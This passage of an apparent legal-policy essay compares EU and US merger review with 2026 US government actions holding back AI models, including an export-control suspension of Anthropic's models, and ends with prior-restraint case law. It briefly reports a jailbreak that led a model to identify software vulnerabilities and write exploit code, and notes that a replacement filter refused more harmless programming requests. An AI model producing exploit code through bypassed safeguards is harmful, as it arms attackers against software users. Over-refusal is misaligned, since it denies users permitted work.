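UPS, which sought €1.74 billion according to a Reuters report by Foo and Meijer, got further on the breach but failed on causation. The General Court (2022) agreed that withholding the final model was a serious breach and noted that the model departed significantly from standard economic practice. But UPS could not show that the Commission would otherwise have cleared the deal, and it had abandoned the purchase as soon as the Commission announced the ban. The Court of Justice's *Termination of the UPS-TNT merger agreement* (2023) confirmed the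 result almost eleven years after the ban.

Under these rulings, a company that abandons a merger after a ban weakens its claim for compensation, yet few sellers will wait four years for a judgment. Companies therefore bear nearly all the cost of an unlawful ban. If compensation were more generous, though, officials who feared a billion-euro award might clear doubtful mergers.

### What the Commission changed

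Within days of the Airtours judgment, Mario Monti, then the competition commissioner, promised that his officials would not repeat the errors the court had found (Chapman, 2002, *Monti vows to iron out errors after Airtours merger ruling*). Two more court defeats that October made larger reforms hard to avoid.

In July 2003 Monti broke up the Merger Task Force, which had reviewed all mergers, and spread its work among departments that specialized in particular industries. Kovacic and colleagues think he did so because the unit, whose logo was a sheriff's badge with a shark inside, had too little supervision and had come to behave like a prosecutor.

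Monti also created the post of chief economist, with a staff of about ten that later grew to 25. The chief economist works on a temporary contract and so does not depend on the Commission for a career. He or she advises the commissioner separately from the officials running the case. The Commission can also ask a panel of officials who are new to a case to reread the evidence and challenge their colleagues. These panels have led to serious changes in some draft decisions. But senior managers can choose not to convene one, and its members know that the colleagues they criticize may sit on the next panel.

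The Commission's results in court have improved since then. Judges have permanently annulled only one ban issued after the reforms, UPS/TNT, although the Commission had to withdraw its Illumina decision for lack of jurisdiction and Three/O2 remains undecided. The UPS case also shows a limit of the reforms. More economists produced more sophisticated evidence, but officials failed to show UPS the final version.

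### Refusals by American judges

American courts review a merger before anyone has banned it, so a court that finds the agency mistaken refuses an injunction. In January 2025 a judge in Texas refused to stop Tempur Sealy from buying the retailer Mattress Firm. The FTC had feared that the deal would push competing mattress brands out of the shops. In November a judge in Illinois refused to stop GTCR's purchase of Surmodics. The FTC then won cases against Edwards Lifesciences in January 2026 and Henkel in August.

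Over a longer period the agency has won more often than it has lost. Only five of the 19 deals on Collins's list closed after a judge refused an injunction.

On both sides of the Atlantic, agencies tend to lose on the evidence when the merging companies are not direct competitors. Microsoft and Tempur Sealy were each buying a company at another stage of the supply chain. The Commission's weakest reasoning, in Tetra Laval and General Electric, also concerned companies that sold different products. Henkel's purchase would have combined the two biggest brands of the same kind of product, which is easier to prove harmful. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that the type of merger explains some defeats that people might otherwise blame on the type of decision-maker.

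A mistaken injunction is almost impossible to detect, because the companies nearly always abandon the merger before any court decides whether it was illegal. European companies can at least learn years later whether a ban was lawful. The FTC's new practice of asking for a final ruling will make mistakes slightly easier to detect, because the judge must decide whether the merger breaks the law, and the losing side can appeal that finding.

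### Why win rates mislead

An agency can raise its win rate by suing only over the clearest cases. Suppose two agencies each face 20 harmful mergers. The first sues over the five clearest and wins every case, but the remaining 15 mergers go through. The second sues over all 20 and wins 12. Its win rate is only 60%, but it stops more than twice as many harmful mergers as the first.

Companies' decisions also distort the figures. If a merger is plainly illegal, the companies' lawyers will usually tell them so, and they drop it or sell part of the business before a judge sees the case. In Dechert's American data for 2024, abandoned mergers outnumbered lawsuits. The agency's easy wins are therefore missing from the court record, and the cases that go to trial are those both sides thought they had a chance of winning. An agency that won about half of those could still be choosing its cases well.

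An agency that loses in court may still have achieved part of what it wanted. GTCR made a concession during the lawsuit, so the judge ruled on a less harmful deal than the one the FTC had first opposed.

Studies of prices after a merger avoid some of these problems. Kovacic and colleagues cite the economist John Kwoka, who found that prices rose on average after a sample of mergers that the American agencies had allowed. This suggests that the agencies were too lenient, at least for mergers like those in the sample. Kovacic and colleagues take no position on whether the EU does better, because they knew of no comparable evidence there.

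### Whether the investigator should also decide

People who have spent a year building a case find it hard to abandon. Kovacic and colleagues describe this difficulty at the American agencies, where even senior managers need determination to stop a case their staff want to bring. European case teams face it too, but American officials know that someone outside the agency will have to agree with them.

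That knowledge changes how they work long before a trial. Lawyers who bring a case based on poor economics risk a public rebuke from a judge, which damages their careers. The three authors say this risk has made agency lawyers more careful than they were forty years earlier. Companies can also refuse a bad settlement because they can take their case to a neutral judge.

The EU relies on procedural rights to restrain officials instead. Companies there can read the file and answer the objections, which they cannot do during an American investigation. But the internal checks are weaker than they look. An independent hearing officer protects the companies' rights but does not question the evidence, and nobody cross-examines witnesses. In the three authors' experience, national governments' representatives always support the proposed decision. The consultations also take so long that the competition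 department has to settle its position about 60 working days into Phase II.

Defenders of the Commission can argue that its officials also expect a judge to review their work, though later. The 2003 reforms support this argument, because three court defeats in one year changed how the whole department operated. But the threat of review is weaker when the judgment comes four years later. Competition commissioners usually serve one term and then move to other work, so Kovacic and colleagues doubt that a possible annulment worries them much. A commissioner may care more about being seen to solve a problem now.

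The argument from expertise has some force. The General Court is not a specialist competition court. Only 172 of the 2,409 cases it completed between 2004 and 2008 were about competition, according to *Judicial Scrutiny of Merger Decisions in the EU, UK and Germany* (Harker, Peyer and Wright, 2011). The errors that led to the reversal of its Three/O2 judgment are the kind that specialists warn about. But judges did not need to be economists to see that the Commission had applied European figures to national markets or withheld its final model. An outsider may catch such errors more easily than a colleague who shares the case team's assumptions.

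It is harder to test whether a duty to sue makes an agency drop sound cases. The incentive certainly exists, because an American agency has to prove its case if it sues but never has to defend a clearance in court. The European Commission has to justify a clearance to the same standard as a ban. Kwoka's price study fits the view that the incentive leads American agencies to drop sound cases.

But having to sue also makes an agency drop unsound cases, and outsiders cannot tell from a closed file whether the case was sound. An agency can also be lenient for reasons other than fear of judges. In 2001 the food company General Mills was able to buy Pillsbury after the FTC's commissioners split two to two over whether to accept a settlement. The power to ban mergers would not have broken the tie.

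Strict courts can also affect an agency that issues its own bans. Harker and colleagues note that a higher standard of proof makes each case more expensive, which may mean fewer cases. The Commission issued 20 bans up to 2007 and 13 in the following 18 years. Stricter courts may be part of the reason, but companies' growing willingness to offer commitments could explain the drop just as well.

Germany's experience suggests that close court review need not discourage an agency from banning mergers. Its competition authority can ban a merger itself, and companies can challenge the ban before a court that may investigate the facts itself. German judges have examined these decisions closely for decades, a tradition that Harker and colleagues trace to the country's constitution. The authority still banned 171 mergers between 1973 and the end of 2007, about five a year, whereas the Commission has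 averaged about one a year. The comparison is rough because the two authorities review different sets of mergers.

By contrast, the three scholars found that judges in the EU and the UK had only recently become more demanding. The scholars think closer scrutiny serves the agencies' purpose, because companies and governments are more likely to trust a merger policy if an independent court checks the people who apply it.

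Britain also used to separate the investigator from the decision-maker without sending every disputed merger to court. The Office of Fair Trading carried out the first review and referred doubtful mergers to another public body, the Competition Commission, which made the final decision but did not choose its cases. Such a separation works only if the second body makes the final decision, which the FTC's administrative judge could not do in the Illumina case.

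## How the US government held back AI models in 2026

Merger authorities work under statutes that set how long firms must wait, who decides and who may object. The US government had no such statute for AI models in 2026, but it held back three of them. It stopped two with an export-control order against the developer Anthropic and delayed the third by asking OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Officials did not ask a judge first in either case. Judges became involved in two other disputes that year, over a Pentagon ban on Anthropic's products and over an attempt by campaign groups to halt the development of frontier models.

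### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

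The normal American waiting period for mergers is also 30 days, but it is mandatory. AI developers do not have to wait, since the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the 30 days as a review before public release. However, the order places them before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public might have to wait longer.

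The order cites only the Constitution and US law in general as its legal basis, without naming a particular statute, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disliked the agency's classification would have little to appeal, though it could decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review would have gaps if major developers declined, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

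### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

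Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) identified the sender as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

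The letter covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic had to know each user's nationality. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check this in real time. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone the same day. It later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on users' citizenship.

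HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The law firm sees it as part of the bureau's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which the bureau tells one company that it needs a license to export a particular product. Such a letter binds the company without a public rule or a hearing. These letters are much closer to the European Commission's provisional interim measures than to anything in American merger law, although the Commission must hear the companies as soon as possible after imposing its measures.

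Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

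Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, considered both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back, but other laboratories could repeat its comparison. The government published no account of its evidence that anyone could test.

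The company trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless programming requests. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

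It is unclear whether the order made anyone safer. The government may have lifted it because the new filter solved a real problem, or because officials accepted that the problem had been small. The episode does show that the government can still act against a model after reviewing it before release. American merger agencies can likewise sue over a deal they have already let through, but they must convince a judge.

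The order also came after the release, so it worked like an order to separate two merged companies, though it was far quicker than most such orders. Anthropic could obey within hours because it had not published either model's weights and controlled access to both.

### Why Anthropic negotiated while its customer sued

Anthropic could have challenged the order in court, but it chose to work with the government. It publicly called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access as soon as possible. It did not say why it decided not to sue.

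One likely reason is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets people challenge agency actions in court. A company must instead argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is usually harder than showing that officials misjudged the evidence.

Anthropic also knew from experience that lawsuits are uncertain. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, and by June one had ruled for it at an early stage while the other had refused it emergency relief. Negotiation ended the Fable order in 18 days. HSF Kramer concluded that other companies may get faster and better results by cooperating with regulators than by suing them.

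On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their research and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Merging companies offer commitments to the European Commission in much the same way when they want to avoid a ban. The EU Merger Regulation sets a deadline for those offers and a legal test for judging them, but Anthropic had neither. Some of its promises continued earlier work with the government, so it may not have made all of them to get the order lifted.

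The court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On June 23, 11 days after the order, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It asked the court to restore its access while the case ran (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026).

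A week later the controls were gone, and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, quotes one of the firm's lawyers saying the case was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

No judge answered that question. Courts normally dismiss a case once the government withdraws the disputed order. They make an exception for short-lived measures that the same plaintiff is likely to face again, but Legion did not try to use it. An agency can therefore often avoid a ruling on whether its order was legal by withdrawing the order quickly. Companies that challenge a European merger ban normally get a ruling, though it may come late.

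### The request to OpenAI and the unpublished framework

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, news organizations reported that the government had also intervened with OpenAI, asking it to release its new model, GPT-5.6, in stages. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials wanted OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. On June 29, GPT-5.6 was still waiting for government approval, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026).

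Officials did not publicly cite a legal basis for the request, and a request does not need one. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but that would have been risky because the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models 13 days before the request became public. OpenAI's customers could not have challenged the delay as easily as Legion challenged the Fable order, because there was no order for a court to set aside.

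It is unclear how much of the delay the government caused. Developers sometimes choose to release a model in stages, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners before anyone ordered it to. Still, in European merger control, the threat of a ban affects far more deals than bans do. The changes that firms make there to win clearance appear in public decisions, whereas the US government's exchanges with OpenAI became public only through the press.

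Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. Officials met the large technology companies at the White House on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. People can download an open model and run it themselves, so its developer cannot withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable. The review would therefore leave out the releases that are hardest to reverse, though the exemption makes sense if those models are too weak to be dangerous.

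The White House completed the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported in September that it was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether participating developers could also share their models with other governments.

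Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the June export controls had made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The licensing label fits what happened in June, when Anthropic could not restore its models without the government's agreement and GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval. It less clearly fits the framework itself, because the executive order forbids officials to read the order as authority for mandatory licensing, and no developer is publicly known to have refused the review and then faced a ban.

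If the system is a form of licensing, it lacks most of the usual features. A license applicant can normally read the criteria, receive a decision with reasons and appeal a refusal. Here the test for a covered model is classified and the rules are unpublished. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to create it through a transparent statute.

The government has since added more voluntary commitments. On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline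 for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves and leave open who may stop a release.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about military purchasing, not the release of a model. But the government again acted against an AI developer without first seeking a court order, and this time the company sued.

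Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on February 24 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26.

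The government then took two sets of measures. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the broader set, in which Trump and Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Separately, on March 3, Hegseth used a 2018 procurement law to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. His department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

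Under the 2018 law, a company that receives notice of such an exclusion has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on March 9 and challenged the broader measures before a district judge in California the same day.

According to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, the California judge granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and called the label a "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She thought the government was probably punishing the company for its speech. The government appealed, but she let the case continue in the meantime and ruled for Anthropic in full in late August. She described the government's evidence justifying its actions as "slim".

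On April 8, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the exclusion but agreed to expedite the case (*Order*, 2026). As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

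On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

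The two courts reached different results partly because they were judging different measures. The broader ones affected companies and agencies that had nothing to do with military systems. The narrower one let a department choose what software it runs, a choice buyers normally have wide freedom to make. Stopping a developer from releasing a model to anyone is more like the broader measures, so judges might be less willing to defer than the D.C. Circuit was, although they also often trust the government on national security in export control cases.

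### A private lawsuit to halt frontier development

Nobody in the government asked a court to stop an AI model in 2026, but the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits did. On November 12, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

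The nonprofits' lawsuit resembles an American merger challenge in its procedure, because the defendant can carry on unless a judge orders it to stop or it agrees to wait. But the nonprofits have a much harder case to make. The FTC goes to court after months of investigation, with documents it has forced the firms to hand over and a statute written to forbid harmful mergers. The nonprofits had no such investigative powers before they sued, and they are asking a judge to apply a general business law to a whole field of research. If they lose, that will be weak evidence of how a court would treat a government agency that had tested one model and found a specific danger.

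### How quickly agencies and courts acted

| Measure | Who could contest it | When it took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, or customers such as Legion | Same day | Lifted after 18 days, with no court ruling |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, by refusing | When OpenAI complied | Model still waiting at the end of June |
| Broader measures against Anthropic | Anthropic, in a district court | From February 27 | Judge paused them 17 days after Anthropic sued |
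| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | Anthropic, in the D.C. Circuit | From March 3, with up to 180 days for removal | Upheld 200 days after Anthropic's petition |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | The five companies, as defendants | Only if a judge orders a halt | Filed on November 12 |

The Fable order took effect faster than any contested merger ban. That seems to favor giving the power to an agency, though judges can also act within hours when a case is urgent, as the appeals court did in the Weyerhaeuser case. If the Commerce Department had gone to court on June 12, it might have obtained a temporary restraining order that night or over the weekend. But it would have needed a law to sue under and written evidence for the judge.

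American courts reviewed the Pentagon's orders much faster than EU courts usually review merger bans. The preliminary injunction took 17 days. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days on an expedited schedule, close to the average length of an American merger lawsuit, whereas the EU's General Court usually takes two to three years. The 17-day and 200-day figures come from a dispute involving one company, Anthropic, which could afford to fight in two courts at once. A smaller developer might have waited longer or given up.

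Having a product offline for even 17 days can be expensive for a company. The Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, so a court had time to step in before the exclusion took full effect. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the Fable order. No court could realistically have reviewed the order before customers lost access, so a judge could only have shortened the shutdown.

The speed of the Fable order also meant that officials never had to set out their case. The Commerce Department lifted its controls before any court had asked to see the evidence behind them. In California, the lawsuit had forced the government to submit its evidence, which is why the judge could call it slim.

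## Could a US agency be given its own power to stop a release?

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline using export-control powers that Congress had not written with AI releases in mind. Congress could instead require developers to notify an agency of a new model, wait, and obey if the agency forbids the release. Similar laws already cover chemicals, share offerings and foreign takeovers, and none requires the government to persuade a judge first. But publishing software may count as speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than the sale of chemicals. The Supreme Court has also made it harder in recent years for agencies to judge their own cases.

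### The chemicals law before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 makes companies notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before they manufacture a new chemical. Congress has tried two ways of letting the EPA stop manufacture when that time runs out. The first resembled American merger law, and the second is closer to the European system.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *TSCA as amended by final bill* (2016) shows the law's old and new texts together. Under the old text, EPA could propose an order banning or limiting a chemical if it had too little information to judge the risk and the chemical might be dangerous or reach many people. EPA had to issue the proposed order at least 45 days before the notice period ended, and the manufacturer then had 30 days to object. A detailed objection kept the order from taking effect, and EPA then had to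 ask a federal district court for an injunction unless the objection had persuaded it to drop the matter.

An objection could therefore arrive with only 15 days left. If the notice period might expire before the case ended, the court could issue a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. EPA had an easier task in court than the FTC has in a merger case, because it did not have to show that the chemical was probably harmful. The court had to grant the injunction if it agreed that the information was insufficient and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer could later have the injunction lifted by supplying the missing test data, unless EPA had started writing a permanent rule.

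If EPA did nothing, the manufacturer could start production after 90 days. EPA says it made formal findings on only about 20% of the notices.

In 2016 Congress removed the objection procedure and reversed the effect of EPA's silence. Under the current U.S. Code, nobody may manufacture a new chemical until EPA has made a finding on it. If EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can begin at once, even before the 90 days are over. If the information is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that bans or limits the chemical as far as necessary, and the order binds the manufacturer when the review period ends. A manufacturer that disagrees must itself petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. If EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the manufacturer's fee and finish the review, but the manufacturer has to keep waiting.

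EPA has missed the deadline most of the time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, gives these figures for the reviews EPA completed:

| Reviews completed in | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022, to May 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals, within 90 days | 7% | 3% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
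| New chemicals, 181 days or more | 53% | 89% | 69% | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| New microorganisms, within 90 days | 93% | 73% | 75% | 92% | 97% | 65% |

The table understates the delays because it leaves out unfinished reviews. In May 2022 EPA was still working on 10% of the chemical notices it had received in 2018.

EPA disputes that it missed its deadlines. Its rules let a manufacturer "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day review period, and EPA obtained suspensions in almost every late case. A chemical manufacturer gains little by refusing to suspend, since it cannot start production without a finding from EPA, whereas a merging company that refuses to wait any longer can force the antitrust agencies to sue.

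The binding orders were probably not the main cause of the delays. EPA had to make a finding on every notice, up from about a fifth of them, while its budget requests for the program stayed roughly level until 2022. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. EPA also blamed manufacturers for sending information late, which forced it to redo its risk assessments. Notices for new microorganisms went through much faster under the same law and the same 90-day limit, though EPA did only 133 of those reviews in the table's period and restricted just one of the products. An agency with a binding veto can evidently finish its reviews on time when it has few cases and they are easy.

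EPA did not use its stronger powers to ban new chemicals outright. Of the 1,163 new-chemical reviews it completed between January 2017 and mid-May 2022, it gave permission without restrictions in 504 and with restrictions in 646. In the other 13, the manufacturer could not sell the chemical until it had supplied more information. The European Commission's record on mergers looks similar, in that it bans few mergers and companies often accept changes to avoid a ban.

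Delay can also harm safety. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed had experienced delays. Six said the wait gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and manufacturers have an interest in faster approvals. But EPA's head of chemical safety agreed before Congress in 2022 that some new chemicals are meant to replace older and riskier ones. An environmental group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure, because the law exists to make sure someone evaluates a chemical before people are exposed to it.

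Members of Congress have since proposed changing the law again. Borst (2026) reported in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that a House draft published in January 2026 would make it harder for EPA to ask for more time. A Senate draft followed in February and focuses on the review of new chemicals, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein.

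### Share offerings and foreign takeovers

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect after 20 days unless the SEC intervenes. The SEC can refuse to let an obviously incomplete statement take effect. If it later finds that a statement is false or misleading, it can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration and halts the offering. In both cases it must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard. The company can challenge the order in an appeals court, but the offering stays halted unless the court decides otherwise.

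The SEC rarely needs a stop order. Companies usually add a clause to their filing that keeps the 20-day waiting period from running out, then wait until the SEC's staff have no more questions, because selling shares over the SEC's objections would be risky. The waiting period formally ends by itself, but it has become close to an approval system without any change in the statute. The same could happen to a release hold if developers thought it unwise to release a model while officials still had questions.

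The SEC also has a narrower task than an AI regulator would. It checks whether a company has told investors the truth. A company can sell shares in a bad business if it describes the business honestly. An agency reviewing an AI model would have to predict what people might do with it.

The president makes the final decision on foreign takeovers. A committee of government departments, led by the Treasury, reviews a deal for 45 days and can investigate for another 45, or 60 in extraordinary cases. The committee can freeze a pending deal during its review. The president then has 15 days to decide. He can ban the deal if he finds credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and other laws don't provide enough protection. Under the statute, courts can't review the president's decision itself.

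That exemption has a limit. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated the company's right to due process by taking its property without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous.

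A law on AI releases could copy this arrangement. A developer would then have a right to see the unclassified evidence but little chance of overturning the ban. Even that right would depend on what the developer stood to lose. Ralls already owned the wind farm companies, whereas a developer under a new law might have no right to release its model until the hold ended. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, therefore advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when.

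### What Freedman requires of a censor

The securities and chemicals laws mainly regulate commerce. When the government requires people to get permission before they speak or publish, courts call this a **prior restraint** and are very suspicious of it. The Supreme Court's 1965 decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* set out the conditions such a requirement must meet.

Ronald Freedman ran a movie theater in Baltimore. Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it, and he deliberately showed one without submitting it. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the licensing procedure was too dangerous to free speech.

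Under the ruling, a censor must, within a short period fixed in advance, either grant a license or go to court to stop the film, where it must prove that the law does not protect the film. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, and the procedure must ensure a prompt final decision in court. Maryland met none of these conditions. Its exhibitors had to bring the case themselves, and in the one earlier case whose length was known, the first court ruling took four months.

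In a 1971 case about obscene photographs seized by customs officers, the Court set specific time limits for "prompt" action. It read the customs statute as giving the government 14 days to start a court case and the trial court 60 days to finish it. Other cases may allow different limits. But the FTC's merger lawsuits since 2015 have taken 190 days on average, more than three times the 60 days a judge would have if the customs deadline applied to an AI release.

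If *Freedman* applied in full, the European arrangement would be unconstitutional in the United States, because companies have to sue to lift a ban. The 2016 chemicals law would also fail, because a manufacturer has to wait for as long as EPA takes. The 1976 version would come close to passing, but it set no deadline for the judge to rule. It held back the chemical for a fixed time, let the manufacturer block the agency's order by objecting, and made the agency go to court.

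The Court has relaxed the rule for some kinds of license. In 1990 it considered a Dallas law that required permits for sex shops and similar businesses. Three justices, whose opinion decided this point, still required prompt decisions and prompt access to a court, but they did not require the city to bring the case. They reasoned that the city was not judging a particular film or book, and that a business that needs a permit to open has a strong incentive to sue. A large AI developer has that incentive too, but a university group that wants to publish a model for free may not, and its situation is closer to Freedman's.

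For permits that don't depend on the content of speech, such as a license to hold a rally in a park, the Court has required still less. But in a 2002 case about Chicago's parks, it said even these permit systems need adequate standards to guide officials, so that courts can review their decisions. The government's current AI review would have trouble meeting that requirement if it became mandatory, because the test for which models it covers is classified.

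Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a law requiring approval before release, treating it as an "administrative" prior restraint, if it included enough procedural protection. They expect much more trouble for a law that classified AI research as secret. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Judges have occasionally accepted such a claim. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, first with a temporary restraining order and then, within three weeks, with a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that autumn after other publications had printed similar information. The court could act quickly against a known publisher, but it could not keep the information secret once other people had it.

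### Is releasing a model speech?

Courts first had to decide whether computer code counts as speech when the government restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a license to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court ruled for him. They held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas. They also held that the licensing rules lacked the protections *Freedman* requires, because officials could take unlimited time over some applications and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

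The rules came from the Commerce Department's export bureau, the same office that later ordered the suspension of Fable 5. But Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent, because the full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. In 2000 another appeals court ruled in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But it added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what a program does. The next year a third appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas the code expressed.

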